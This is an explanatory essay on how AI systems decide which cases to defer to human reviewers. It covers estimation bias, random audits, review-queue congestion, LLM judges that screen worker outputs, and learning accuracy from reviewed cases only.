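Choosing from the top of a noisy ranking also leads to overestimation, an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option can reach the top either by being good or because its estimate happens to be too high. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

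The effect grows with the number of options. If a million cases all had the same benefit and the errors in estimating it had a standard deviation of 1, the top thousand estimates would be too high by 3.37 on average.

In the bell-curve example with r = 0.5, the true benefits have a standard deviation of 1, and unbiased estimates of them would have a standard deviation of 2. The estimates for the top thousand cases average 7.7 units, but the true benefits of those cases average 2.7. Reviewing them is still better than reviewing random cases. But anyone who calculated the price of review time from the raw estimates would get a figure that is far too high, and might hire people because of it.

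The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper replaced some of its simulated figures, but the expected disappointment still shrank as that spread grew. A few enormous cases would probably stay near the top of the list despite the noise.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that combines each estimate with what the designer knew beforehand. In the bell-curve case, this shrinks each estimate's distance from the average to a fraction r² of its original size. With r = 0.5 and an average of 1, an estimate of 7.7 becomes 1 + 0.25 × 6.7, or about 2.7, the correct value.

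If all the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment corrects the forecast but doesn't change the order of the cases. If some kinds of case are harder to estimate than others, it changes which ones people should see. Suppose two kinds of case both have true benefits that average 1 unit with a standard deviation of 1, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first kind and 3 for the second. The adjustment keeps 80% of an estimate's distance from the average for the first kind and only 10% for the second. An estimate of 4 for the first kind becomes 3.4, while an estimate of 7 for the second becomes 1.6, so the reviewer should see the first case even though its raw estimate was lower.

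Estimates for value questions are probably among the noisiest, since few systems have records of what people later endorsed. A raw ranking would then put too many of these cases at the top, and an adjusted ranking might leave nearly all of them out. I find the second result more worrying, because it comes from ignorance about these cases but could easily be mistaken for evidence that they don't need review. The adjustment also requires knowing the average benefit and the size of the errors for each kind of case, which a designer can't learn from cases selected by a score.

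### What random audits can show

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random for review, whatever their score. Suppose the organisation uses all 1,000 reviews this way and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 errors in a million decisions. Lowering that limit to 100 errors would take about 30,000 audits with no errors found, which would use the entire review budget for two and a half years.

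Audits are even less useful against rare disasters. If ten of the million decisions are catastrophic, auditing one case in a thousand has a 1% chance of catching any of them, and the first catch would take more than eight years on average. People would have to audit about 67,000 cases for an even chance of finding one within the month. Protection against rare and severe errors has to come from other sources, such as a score designed to detect them or complaints from the people affected.

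Random audits can't settle how concentrated the loss is. A random sample of 1,000 cases contains on average one case from the top 0.1% by loss, and more than a third of such samples contain none. The organisation may learn its overall error rate fairly well and still have little idea whether the Pareto exponent of its losses is 1.5 or 3.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors notice only half of them, the limit after 1,000 clean audits is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The errors they miss may be the ones that matter most. For example, Black and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the IRS's random audits understate evasion by high earners. Similarly, an auditor reading a eulogy that leaves out the father's drinking would probably find it competent and record no error, whatever the family thought of it.

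Even so, some random audits are worthwhile because they replace only the least valuable reviews on the ranked list. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5 and a perfect score, moving 100 of the 1,000 reviews to random cases reduces the loss avoided from 10% of the total to 9.7%. Moving 500 reduces it to 7.9%. If 100 audits in one month find no errors, the upper limit on that month's error rate is still 3%, but ten such months lower the limit to 0.3%, provided the system and the cases haven't changed. Audits also supply labelled cases for training. Reserving about a tenth of the reviews for audits therefore seems a sensible starting point.

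Audits can sample some groups of cases more heavily than others. The IRS sample was stratified, so the agency drew returns from different groups at different known rates, then weighted the results to represent all taxpayers. A moderation team could audit political posts at ten times the rate of holiday photographs and, with the same weighting, still get an unbiased estimate of the whole platform's error rate.

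### More reviewers or a better score

An organisation could spend money on more reviewers or on a better ranking. Perdomo compares these options for public programmes such as tutoring and vaccination, in which a planner can serve only a share α of the population. His prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equally small improvement in prediction. When benefits follow a bell curve and their average is small compared with their spread, the ratio lies between r/(4α) and r/α. With r = 0.5 and capacity for one case in a thousand, that is between 125 and 500, so hiring seems overwhelmingly better.

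Much of that advantage comes from the units. The ratio compares equal absolute steps, and adding 0.001 to a capacity of 0.001 means doubling the number of reviewers, while adding 0.001 to the correlation means improving it from 0.500 to 0.501. Ten per cent more reviewers would increase the loss avoided by about 9%, nearly the same as the 10% gain from raising the correlation by ten per cent, from 0.50 to 0.55. Perdomo says that the decision depends on both the ratio and the cost of each step. At very small budgets, it may depend almost entirely on the costs.

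Perdomo also limits the result to goods that help most of the people who receive them. This condition can fail for deferral, since a reviewer may do worse than the system on many cases.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies a planner who wants to find as many as possible of the people in greatest need. Capacity limits how many the planner can find. If 1% of cases need a reviewer and reviewers can see only 0.1%, even perfect prediction reaches just one in ten of the cases that need review. The paper proves that when capacity is far below the number in need, and the predictor is at least moderately informative, expanding capacity helps more than an equal absolute improvement in prediction. Better prediction matters most when the predictor explains almost none of the variation in need, or when it explains nearly all of it and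 capacity matches the number in need.

They tested this on records of 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. An agency that screened the 10% of jobseekers whom the model ranked highest would have found 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for more than a year. Screening 25% would have found 56%. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper did only 1–8% worse than the full model, so an agency could use the tree and spend the savings on caseworkers. However, these capacities are at least a hundred times larger than one case in a thousand, so the evidence for budgets that small comes from the theorem rather than the German data.

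The advantage of adding capacity over improving the score also depends on counting every person found as equally important. Under that objective, a fairly good score already fills a small number of places mostly with people who qualify, and finding the most extreme among them adds nothing. In the lopsided example, the two improvements help almost equally. With 1,000 reviews and r = 0.5, the loss avoided was 1.8%. Doubling the reviews would raise it to 3.0%, and improving the correlation to 0.6 would raise it to 2.9%. With bell-curve benefits, doubling the reviews raises it from 0.27% to 0.52%, while the better score raises it only to 0.30%.

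*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in a simulation based on a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. The planner could spend money on $100 cash transfers or on $13 household surveys that help identify the poor. When success meant the number of poor households reached, a programme that surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% of them divided its money about right, and both shares should grow together as the budget grew. When a dollar instead counted for more the poorer its recipient was, the same programme was spending too little on surveys, and a planner starting from nothing should put much of the early money into them.

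The choice between hiring reviewers and improving the score therefore depends partly on how the organisation weights mistakes. If a badly judged eulogy and a clumsy birthday message each count as one error, hiring more reviewers will usually look better. If the eulogy counts a hundred times as much, a score that distinguishes them may be worth more than a second team of reviewers.

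## Review queues and automated screening

The budgets in the last two sections were weekly or monthly totals. Cases don't arrive evenly, so a team with enough hours on average can still keep people waiting for days. This wait, the queueing delay, depends on how close the deferral rate is to the rate at which reviewers can review cases.

### Why average capacity is not enough

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random moments, one reviewer takes them in turn, and reviews vary in length. The average time from deferral to decision is then

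mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a reviewer who can finish 10 cases an hour, this gives:

| Deferrals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

The last column comes from Little's law, under which the average number of cases in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each case spends there.

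In every row the reviewer has enough time on average, but cases still wait because arrivals and review times are irregular. If no case arrives for twenty minutes, the reviewer can't recover that time, and when eight cases then arrive together, most of them have to wait. A busier reviewer has fewer gaps to catch up in. If cases arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly six minutes, nobody would wait even at 9.9 cases an hour. If only the review times were made equal, the average wait at that rate would fall from 9.9 hours to about 5.

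Sharing one list among many reviewers helps more. If ten reviewers have separate lists that each receive 9.9 cases an hour, a case takes ten hours on average to be completed, including the wait. If they share a single list that receives 99 cases an hour, the average falls to about one hour, because nobody sits idle while a colleague's cases pile up.

Delay can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose each review avoids a loss of 1 unit, less 0.1 units for every hour the case spends in the system. At 9 deferrals an hour, the reviewer avoids 9 units of loss an hour and delay reduces this benefit by 0.9 units, for a net gain of 8.1. At 9.9 deferrals an hour, the reviewer completes 10% more reviews, but delay reduces the benefit by 9.9 units, so the net gain is zero.

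The best rate in this example is exactly 9 cases an hour. At that rate, one more case adds ten hours of waiting in total, one for itself and nine for the cases behind it. A deferral rule that evaluates each case separately omits those nine hours.

The formula no longer applies above 10 deferrals an hour, because the backlog grows without limit. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies this boundary for systems whose reliability drifts over time. If the system becomes unreliable enough, no deferral rule can maintain a given safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. For example, a safety standard might normally require 9 reviews an hour. If a faulty update raises that to 12, the backlog grows by 2 cases an hour, regardless of the order in which cases are reviewed. The operator then has to relax the standard, find more reviewers, or give the system fewer decisions.

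Short periods of drift are easier to handle. In one of the paper's policies, the system defers more readily while its reliability is low and uses the queue as a "risk capacitor", storing doubtful cases until reviewers can get to them. This helps only if reviewers later have time to catch up.

### A rule that responds to the queue

Lykouris and Weng model a social media platform where at most one post arrives in each short period. The system's only information about a new post is its type, meaning the features that a classifier can detect. Posts of the same type can differ in how much harm they do per period, and this harm is counted as negative if people are better off for seeing the post. In the basic version, the system is given the distribution of harm within each type, but only a reviewer can discover how much harm a particular post does.

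Each type of post also has a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods in which people still look at the post. The chance of finishing a review in a given period depends on the type, since a video may take longer than a line of text, and on how many reviewers are working. The number of reviewers and the flow of posts change over time, and the system has no forecast of either.

When a post arrives, the system keeps it if posts of its type do no net harm on average and removes it otherwise. It then decides whether to add the post to the review queue. At the end of each period, it chooses which waiting post the reviewers should work on. A reviewer can reverse the decision to keep or remove a post, but until then a harmful post that was kept stays visible and a wrongly removed one stays hidden.

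Let r be the expected loss per period from the system's own decision. If every post causes harm of either +1 or −1 per period, r is the probability that the decision is wrong. A post that nobody reviews has an expected loss of r × ℓ over its lifetime of ℓ periods. If a reviewer gets to it after d periods, where d < ℓ, the expected loss is r × d.

Their rule is called BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. "Idiosyncrasy" refers to the way a post can differ from the average of its type. The rule sends a post to review if

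β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β is a small weight. The left side measures the loss that a review could avoid, and the right side stands in for the delay that one more post would cause.

Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(K × ℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime of any type. With four types and a longest lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is 1/200. If the system misclassifies 40% of the posts in a type that lasts 10,000 periods, the left side is 20, so the system keeps sending these posts until more than 20 are waiting. If it misclassifies only 5%, it stops once three are waiting. It also stops at three for a type with 40% errors and a lifetime of 1,000 periods, because most of the audience will be gone by the time a long queue clears.

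The reviewers then take the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and start with its oldest post.

The queue here works like the adjustable price that Balseiro and colleagues used for budgets. Each admitted post lengthens the queue by one and each finished review shortens it by one, so the standard for admission rises during a rush and falls when more reviewers come on duty, without anyone forecasting either. Lykouris and Weng use this correspondence in their proof, replacing Lagrange multipliers with queue lengths.

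### Why two fixed thresholds fail

Platforms commonly use two thresholds on expected harm. The system keeps posts below the lower one, removes posts above the upper one, and sends those in between to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng point out that expected harm can be a poor guide to how much a review would help. For example, posts of one type might have a harm of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Their expected harm is zero, so they look borderline, but the expected loss from leaving one unreviewed is only 0.05 per period. In another type, 90% of posts have a harm of −1 and 10% have a harm of +6. Their expected harm is −0.3, and the expected loss is 0.6. With thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2, the system would send the first type to reviewers and keep the second without review, although reviewing a post of the second type avoids twelve times as much expected loss.

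Setting the thresholds on r instead of average harm would fix that problem, but the thresholds would still not change with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng give the example of a stream of posts of a single type. A post arrives every period, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. A fixed threshold sends either all of these posts to review or none of them.

If it sends none, each post loses r × ℓ, although the reviewers could have avoided half of the total loss. If it sends all of them, the queue grows by one post every two periods. When reviewers take the oldest post first, each new post soon waits longer than its lifetime, and the reviewers spend all their time on posts that nobody looks at any more. (Taking the newest post first would avoid this. Half of the posts would get a prompt review and the rest would get none, which is close to the best possible result when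 all posts are alike.)

BACID handles the same stream well. With a lifetime of 10,000 periods and r = 0.4, β is 1/100 and the queue fills to about 41 posts. From then on, the system admits a new post about as often as the reviewers finish one. Each admitted post waits roughly 80 periods, less than 1% of its lifetime. The extra loss from waiting is about 16 units per arriving post, compared with 2,000 units when the threshold sends nothing to review.

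The general guarantee bounds regret, the average extra loss per period compared with an idealised planner. The planner knows the average flow of posts and reviewers and gets every admitted post reviewed at once, but its admissions must fit the review capacity within each window of w periods. Lykouris and Weng prove that a fixed threshold can have regret proportional to the lifetime ℓ, while BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to w × √(K × ℓ), plus a term for the number of types. Making posts last 100 times as long therefore multiplies the threshold's regret by 100 in such cases, but the w × √(K × ℓ) term by only 10. They also give a setting in which any deterministic rule that stays the same over time has regret of at least √ℓ/6, so no such rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √ℓ.

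The window w matters when reviewers work at different times from the people posting. A planner who can assign this morning's posts to tonight's reviewers has a long window, and the guarantee relative to that planner is weak. If the designer knows w and adjusts β to it, regret grows only with √w. In simulations where the system knew how costs varied within each type, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion, even those that could adapt to changing arrivals and staffing.

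A real classifier may distinguish thousands of types. BACID always admits a post if no other post of its type is waiting, so with 10,000 types it could admit 10,000 posts, one of each type, however long the queue already is. A later version in the same paper groups types with similar review times and counts all the posts waiting in each group.

Two assumptions limit the use of BACID for value questions. Reviewers in the model always discover how harmful a post really is, which a stranger reading a eulogy cannot do. The model also lets the system act first and a reviewer correct it later, which works for a post that stays online for days but not for a eulogy that a mourner has already read aloud. The system has to hold such a case until someone reviews it, so the deferral rule needs a penalty for making people wait.

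### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

In the model by Saketos and colleagues, a language model drafts an answer to each query and reports its confidence. The system either sends the answer or puts the query in a queue for experts, who always answer correctly. Wrong answers and reviews each have a fixed cost, and every query in the queue adds a holding cost each round.

The best policy is to defer a query when its expected error cost exceeds the marginal cost of deferral (see the section on choosing cases). The marginal cost is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from having one more query in the queue. To calculate it, the designer works backwards from the last round, where the only later cost is that of clearing the remaining queue. At each earlier round, the designer uses the costs already calculated for the next round to determine whether deferring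 or answering has the lower expected cost for each possible backlog.

Suppose the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a query waits after the round in which it arrives. In each round, the experts finish one review with probability 0.35 and otherwise finish none. A query that joins an empty queue spends an average of 1/0.35, or 2.86, rounds there, so its expected waiting penalty is 0.03 × 1.86, or about 0.06. Each query already in the queue adds an average of 2.86 rounds to the wait. The total expected penalty for deferral is therefore at least 0.31, so the system should never defer an answer that is more than 69% likely to be right.

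| Queries already waiting | Rounds charged for waiting | Lowest possible cost of deferral | Highest accuracy at which the system defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 4.71 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 2 | 7.57 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 3 | 10.43 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 4 | 13.29 | 0.65 | 35% |

An answer that is 60% likely to be right can go to an expert when one query is waiting, but the system should send it unreviewed when two are waiting. When four are waiting, any answer with more than a 35% chance of being right goes out unreviewed, even if it is probably wrong.

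These thresholds are exact in the last round of the period, when no later query can join the queue. In earlier rounds, a deferral may delay queries that haven't arrived yet, so the true threshold can be lower than the table shows. For the same reason, if a rush is likely in an hour, the system should start saving its experts' time now.

The exact policy of Saketos and colleagues takes future congestion into account, but it needs more information than BACID, which can read current congestion from the queue. The designer has to know how often each confidence level occurs, how accurate the answers are at that level, and how quickly the experts work. Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD, a version that learns the accuracies, on medical exam questions. When the experts could clear every deferral before the next round, no queue formed, so tracking it brought no benefit. When the experts worked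 more slowly, a comparison method that ignored the queue had much higher regret than KL-PBD.

Some companies already adjust their escalation thresholds to staffing. OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can change the thresholds of its automated customer-service agents when staff are short (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*).

Under any of these rules, two identical cases can get different treatment because one arrived at a busier time. A bank can probably defend this for two payments with the same risk of fraud, but it is harder to defend giving a family's eulogy a second reader only because the daughter wrote on a quiet Sunday. To make treatment more equal, a designer could reserve some capacity for a particular kind of case regardless of the backlog, and use the value of review time elsewhere to measure how much other cases lose.

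### An automated judge in front of the reviewers

Software can also shorten the queue by doing part of the work before a person sees the case. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a service desk where a chatbot handles each task first and a human agent takes over if necessary. Relying more on the chatbot reduces congestion for the human agents but makes the chatbot stage more expensive.

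Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, consider a system in which a language model judges the outputs of AI workers, such as reports or pieces of code. The system sends each output either to this judge or directly to a human reviewer. The judge returns outputs it rates as bad to the workers, who try again, and passes the rest on to the reviewers. Reviewers can also return an output for rework, and no output leaves the system until a reviewer approves it.

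This arrangement therefore affects throughput, the number of approved outputs per hour, but not coverage. People review everything the organisation releases, with or without the judge.

A judge can wrongly reject a good output or wrongly accept a bad one. Suppose the workers get 40 out of 100 outputs wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the 60 good ones and accepts 30% of the 40 bad ones. The judge then passes 54 good outputs and 12 bad ones, so the reviewers read 66 outputs instead of 100. However, the judge also sends 6 good outputs back for unnecessary rework.

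Suppose also that there are 100 workers and plenty of tasks. Each worker produces one output an hour, each reviewer reads one output an hour and recognises every mistake, and the judge can screen 50 outputs an hour. How much the system should use the judge then depends on the number of reviewers.

With fewer than 33 reviewers, human time is the bottleneck and every output should go through the judge. Of every 66 outputs the reviewers read, 54 are good, so each reviewer approves 0.82 outputs an hour, compared with 0.6 without screening. At 33 reviewers, the judge reaches its limit of 50 outputs an hour.

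With 33 to 83 reviewers, the judge should run at full capacity while the remaining outputs go directly to people. In this range, each additional reviewer adds 0.6 approved outputs an hour, because the extra outputs they review have not been screened.

With 83 reviewers, all 100 workers are busy as well. With more reviewers than that, the system should use the judge less, even though the judge has spare capacity. With 90 reviewers and full screening, the reviewers would approve 57 outputs an hour and 7 of them would have nothing to do. Screening 29 outputs instead of 50 keeps all 90 busy and raises approvals to 58.2 an hour. Lin and Zhang call the problem with full screening a rework trap, because each good output that the judge rejects takes up worker time that could have gone to a new task.

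With 100 reviewers or more, people can read everything that the workers produce, so the system should bypass the judge.

| Reviewers | Outputs screened per hour | Approved per hour | Approved without the judge | Gain from one more reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 16.4 | 12 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 50 | 43.2 | 36 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 29 | 58.2 | 54 | 0.18 |
| 110 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The last column shows how many more outputs would be approved for each additional unit of review time. Adding a judge raises this number when reviewers are very scarce and lowers it when there are almost enough of them. A manager deciding whether to hire more reviewers should therefore calculate the number with the judge in place.

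Which tasks are best to screen also depends on whether reviewers or workers are the bottleneck. Suppose the judge is strict on one kind of task, rejecting 30% of good outputs and accepting 5% of bad ones, and lenient on another, rejecting 2% of good outputs and accepting 50% of bad ones. If workers get 40% of both kinds wrong, about 95% of the outputs that reach reviewers are good under the strict screen, compared with 75% under the lenient one, so the strict screen makes better use of reviewers when they are the bottleneck. When workers are the bottleneck, the lenient screen is better because it passes 59 good outputs per 100 produced, while the strict screen passes 42. Lin and Zhang prove that this priority can reverse, and that between the two extremes a mixture of task types can achieve more than either type alone.

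Their calculation uses average rates, so it doesn't give waiting times. With exactly 83 reviewers, the workers, the judge and the reviewers would always be busy, and the first table in this section shows how long queues become then. Lin and Zhang keep queues from growing without limit by restricting how many tasks enter service at each stage. They prove that the resulting throughput approaches the theoretical maximum as the system grows.

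To increase coverage, an organisation might let the judge release outputs without human approval. In the example, 12 of every 66 released outputs would then be wrong, or 18%, compared with 40% if the workers released everything. This would make the judge's job much riskier, because no reviewer would catch the bad outputs it accepted. For value questions, a designer may not know the judge's error rates. If the judge and the worker were trained on similar data, both might rate a eulogy as good for the same mistaken reason.

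### When several agents share one person

In the queues described so far, the system had to choose between its own answer and a reviewer's. An AI agent can also keep looking for information it lacks or work on another part of the task. Wang and colleagues study several agents working for one person, each without some information it needs. In their main example, a procurement manager has delegated several purchases, and one agent is missing the maximum acceptable delivery time.

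The eulogy fits this setting better than it fits a moderation queue. The assistant can ask the daughter, who is much more likely than a reviewer at the company to know what the family wants. It could also search her earlier messages for signs of how the family talks about her father's drinking.

In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also have a question waiting for the person, who is available in only some periods and answers at most one question at a time. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws the question.

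The answer may not be in the records at all, so each failed search makes the next one less promising. If the answer is there with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is there, then the chance of success after k failures is

p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 30%. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and 8% after three. Once an agent has finished its other work, the best policy depends only on the number of failed searches, and two thresholds determine whether the agent should search again or ask.

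An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask earlier, because the person can reply while it works and the wait may not delay the task, whereas a search would take time away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do has more reason to search first. Whether to ask first therefore depends on the agent's schedule as well as its uncertainty, and a rule based on confidence alone would leave out the schedule.

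In the model, each question has a direct cost for interrupting the person and another for the time they take to answer. It can also delay other agents' questions. Wang and colleagues measure this delay with a "pairwise price of shared attention". They calculate the lowest expected cost of two tasks when both agents share the person, then subtract what each task would cost if its agent had the person to itself.

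For example, suppose two agents can't search and have no other work, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 3 units on one task and 1 on the other. If each agent had the person to itself, it would wait two periods on average, and the losses would be 6 and 2 units. If they share the person, the best plan is to answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits four periods on average, so the total loss is 10 units instead of 8, and the pairwise price is 2. If the less urgent agent had a week of other work, the price would be close to zero.

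Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy that scores each task separately is always optimal. An example with three agents shows why. A manager answers one question an hour, and none of the agents can search. Agent A has one hour of other work, after which each hour of delay carries a penalty of 2 units. Agents B and C each have two hours of other work, after which their penalties are 5 and 10 units an hour, respectively.

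If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first and B second, and neither is delayed. The same is true of A and C. A separate score for each agent would therefore have to rank A above both B and C. But when all three are waiting, answering A first makes either B or C an hour late, for a penalty of at least 5. Answering A last makes A two hours late, for a penalty of only 4. So A should move from first place to last when both B and C are waiting.

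In this example, all three pairwise penalties are zero at the start because any two agents can share the manager without delay. A penalty arises only when all three need answers. Adding up the pairwise penalties is therefore an approximation, but solving the whole problem exactly is impractical beyond a few tasks because the number of possible states grows exponentially.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy uses these prices to decide what each agent should do and which question the person should answer. It is optimal when at most two agents still lack information. If the person has to supply every missing answer, the policy's cost is at most twice the minimum. In 864 artificial test cases with three or four tasks each, its average cost was 0.07% above the minimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. In a smaller study where language-model agents carried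 out procurement tasks, the policy had the lowest average cost in every setting tested.

These results assume that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed and that the person's answers are always correct. The second assumption is fairly reasonable for a delivery time specification, but less so for the daughter's answer about the drinking, which she may give between two phone calls and feel differently about the next morning. The model also treats every answer as an equal burden, even if the question is the tenth she has been asked that evening.

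## Learning when only reviewed cases reveal their errors

To set the queue thresholds above, the designer must know how often the system is right on each kind of case. Usually the organisation has to learn this from the reviews themselves. It normally finds out whether an answer was right only if a person reviews the case, a condition researchers call selective feedback. The deferral policy therefore also determines which of the system's errors the organisation discovers.

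### How one lucky answer can end the evidence

In the example with an expert queue, the system should defer an answer only if its chance of being right is below 69%, even when the queue is empty. Suppose the system is right half the time on some class of cases, but nobody knows this yet. An obvious policy is to keep a running average of the system's accuracy on the class and defer while that average is below 69%. We ignore delay here, so each result arrives before the next case.

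If the system's answer on the first reviewed case is right, its average is 100%, and it answers every later case itself. No more reviews take place, so the average stays at 100%. If the first answer is wrong, reviews continue, but three right answers in a row would then raise the average to 75% and also end the reviews. Across all such sequences, the policy ends up accepting the class about 60% of the time. Each accepted case then has an expected loss of 0.5 units, compared with 0.31 for a review.

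Underestimates of the system's accuracy mostly correct themselves. If the system is right 90% of the time on a class of cases but gets the first reviewed case wrong, reviews continue and the average rises. An overestimate can last forever, because the organisation may stop reviewing that class and no longer see the errors. Its records will therefore tend to overstate the system's accuracy on classes it has stopped reviewing.

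Saketos and colleagues simulated a policy that accounted for the backlog but relied on running averages. They ran it 100 times on each of nine combinations of language model and question set. In all nine, runs with fewer deferrals tended to have higher regret relative to a policy that knows the accuracies from the start, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. On one combination, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 units under identical settings.

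### A lower bound instead of an average

KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, replaces the running average with the lowest accuracy that the evidence still leaves plausible. It sorts queries into K confidence levels and keeps a separate record for each. After n completed reviews at a level, with an observed accuracy of h, the lower bound is the smallest q, no greater than h, for which

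n × kl(h, q) ≤ log T + log log T

where T is the number of queries in the whole period. The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

kl(h, q) = h × log(h/q) + (1 − h) × log((1 − h)/(1 − q))

which grows as a true accuracy of q becomes a worse explanation for an observed accuracy of h. A level without any completed reviews has a lower bound of zero.

With 100,000 queries, the right-hand side is about 14. One correct review gives a lower bound of roughly one in a million, so the system keeps deferring. The table shows how many reviews a level needs before its lower bound passes 69.4%, the exact threshold for an empty queue. The last column gives the total loss from reviewing cases that the system could have answered at a lower loss.

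| Accuracy of the level | Reviews needed | Loss from unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 12 |
| 90% | about 115 | 24 |
| 79% | about 600 | 58 |

(These figures are illustrations. They assume that the observed accuracy equals the true one and that the threshold stays where it is.)

KL-PBD then calculates the marginal cost of deferral as if the lower bounds were the true accuracies, so the backlog still affects each decision. It sends queries at a level nobody has reviewed to the experts, unless the queue is so long that the marginal cost of deferral exceeds the loss from an answer that is certain to be wrong. Because the lower bounds are pessimistic, the algorithm overestimates how many later queries will need review. It can therefore overestimate future congestion and accept an answer that the best policy would have deferred.

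The algorithm comes with two guarantees. Let γ be the smallest gap, ignoring exact ties, between any level's true accuracy and any threshold the best policy uses. Regret then grows at most in proportion to

K × log T / γ

If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, regret still grows no faster than √(K × T), apart from logarithmic factors. Increasing the number of queries from 100,000 to 400,000 raises log T by only 12%. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

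Regret here measures KL-PBD against the best policy that uses the same confidence levels. If those levels barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, KL-PBD can have almost no regret and still miss many errors.

### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The experiments used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). A language model answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The two main models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, are very small by current standards. Each run had 100,000 queries, with the same penalties and expert speed as in the queue example. KL-PBD+ is a variant that requires less evidence before accepting a level.

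| Questions | Model | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Running average | Score taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| GSM8K | 0.6B | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| NuminaMath | 4B | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| NuminaMath | 0.6B | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| MedMCQA | 4B | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| MedMCQA | 0.6B | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

The entries are average regret, in units of one wrong answer. The last column is for a policy that treats the score as calibrated, so it interprets 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

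The assumption that unanimous answers are certain to be correct was badly wrong on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that makes this assumption never sends unanimous answers to an expert, so their errors are never revealed. Its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+.

On the mathematics questions the score was informative, and taking it at face value beat plain KL-PBD in two of the four cases. With a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, taking the score at face value even beat KL-PBD+ on NuminaMath after 100,000 queries, by 102 to 115, although the order had reversed by 200,000. Relearning what a good score already shows can therefore make results worse. But telling a good score from a bad one requires some labels, which are right answers recorded by a reviewer. A hundred random reviews of unanimous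 answers would find about 21 errors if the model were right 79% of the time, and none if unanimous answers were always right.

Learning about a better model also takes longer, because fewer of its answers need review. Halfway through one GSM8K run, KL-PBD had collected 9,901 labels for the smaller model and only 2,649 for the larger one. The larger model's lower bounds were therefore looser, and the system kept deferring at levels where the best policy had stopped.

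Learning was hardest when the penalty for a review was high but reviews were still worth requesting. In an artificial test with 50,000 queries and a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, average regret was 72 with no penalty for a review, 146 with a review penalty of 0.25, and 432 with a review penalty of 1. With a review penalty of 3, regret was zero because no answer was worth reviewing and there was nothing to learn.

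Tight budgets probably resemble the expensive case. The main experiments allowed about 35 reviews per 100 queries, but an organisation that reviews 1,000 of its million monthly decisions would use more than half of its monthly reviews to clear a single level with 79% accuracy.

### When labels also set the default

In these experiments, the labels affected only the choice between accepting and deferring, because the model's answers were fixed. On a social media platform, labels also affect posts that nobody reviews. If reviewers find most posts of some type harmful, the platform can start removing that type automatically. Lykouris and Weng show that the usual learning methods therefore underestimate the value of labels.

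The BACID rule assumes that the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed is known. When it isn't, the usual method is the optimism used in bandit algorithms, which here means assuming the highest loss that is still plausible. KL-PBD similarly assumes the lowest plausible accuracy.

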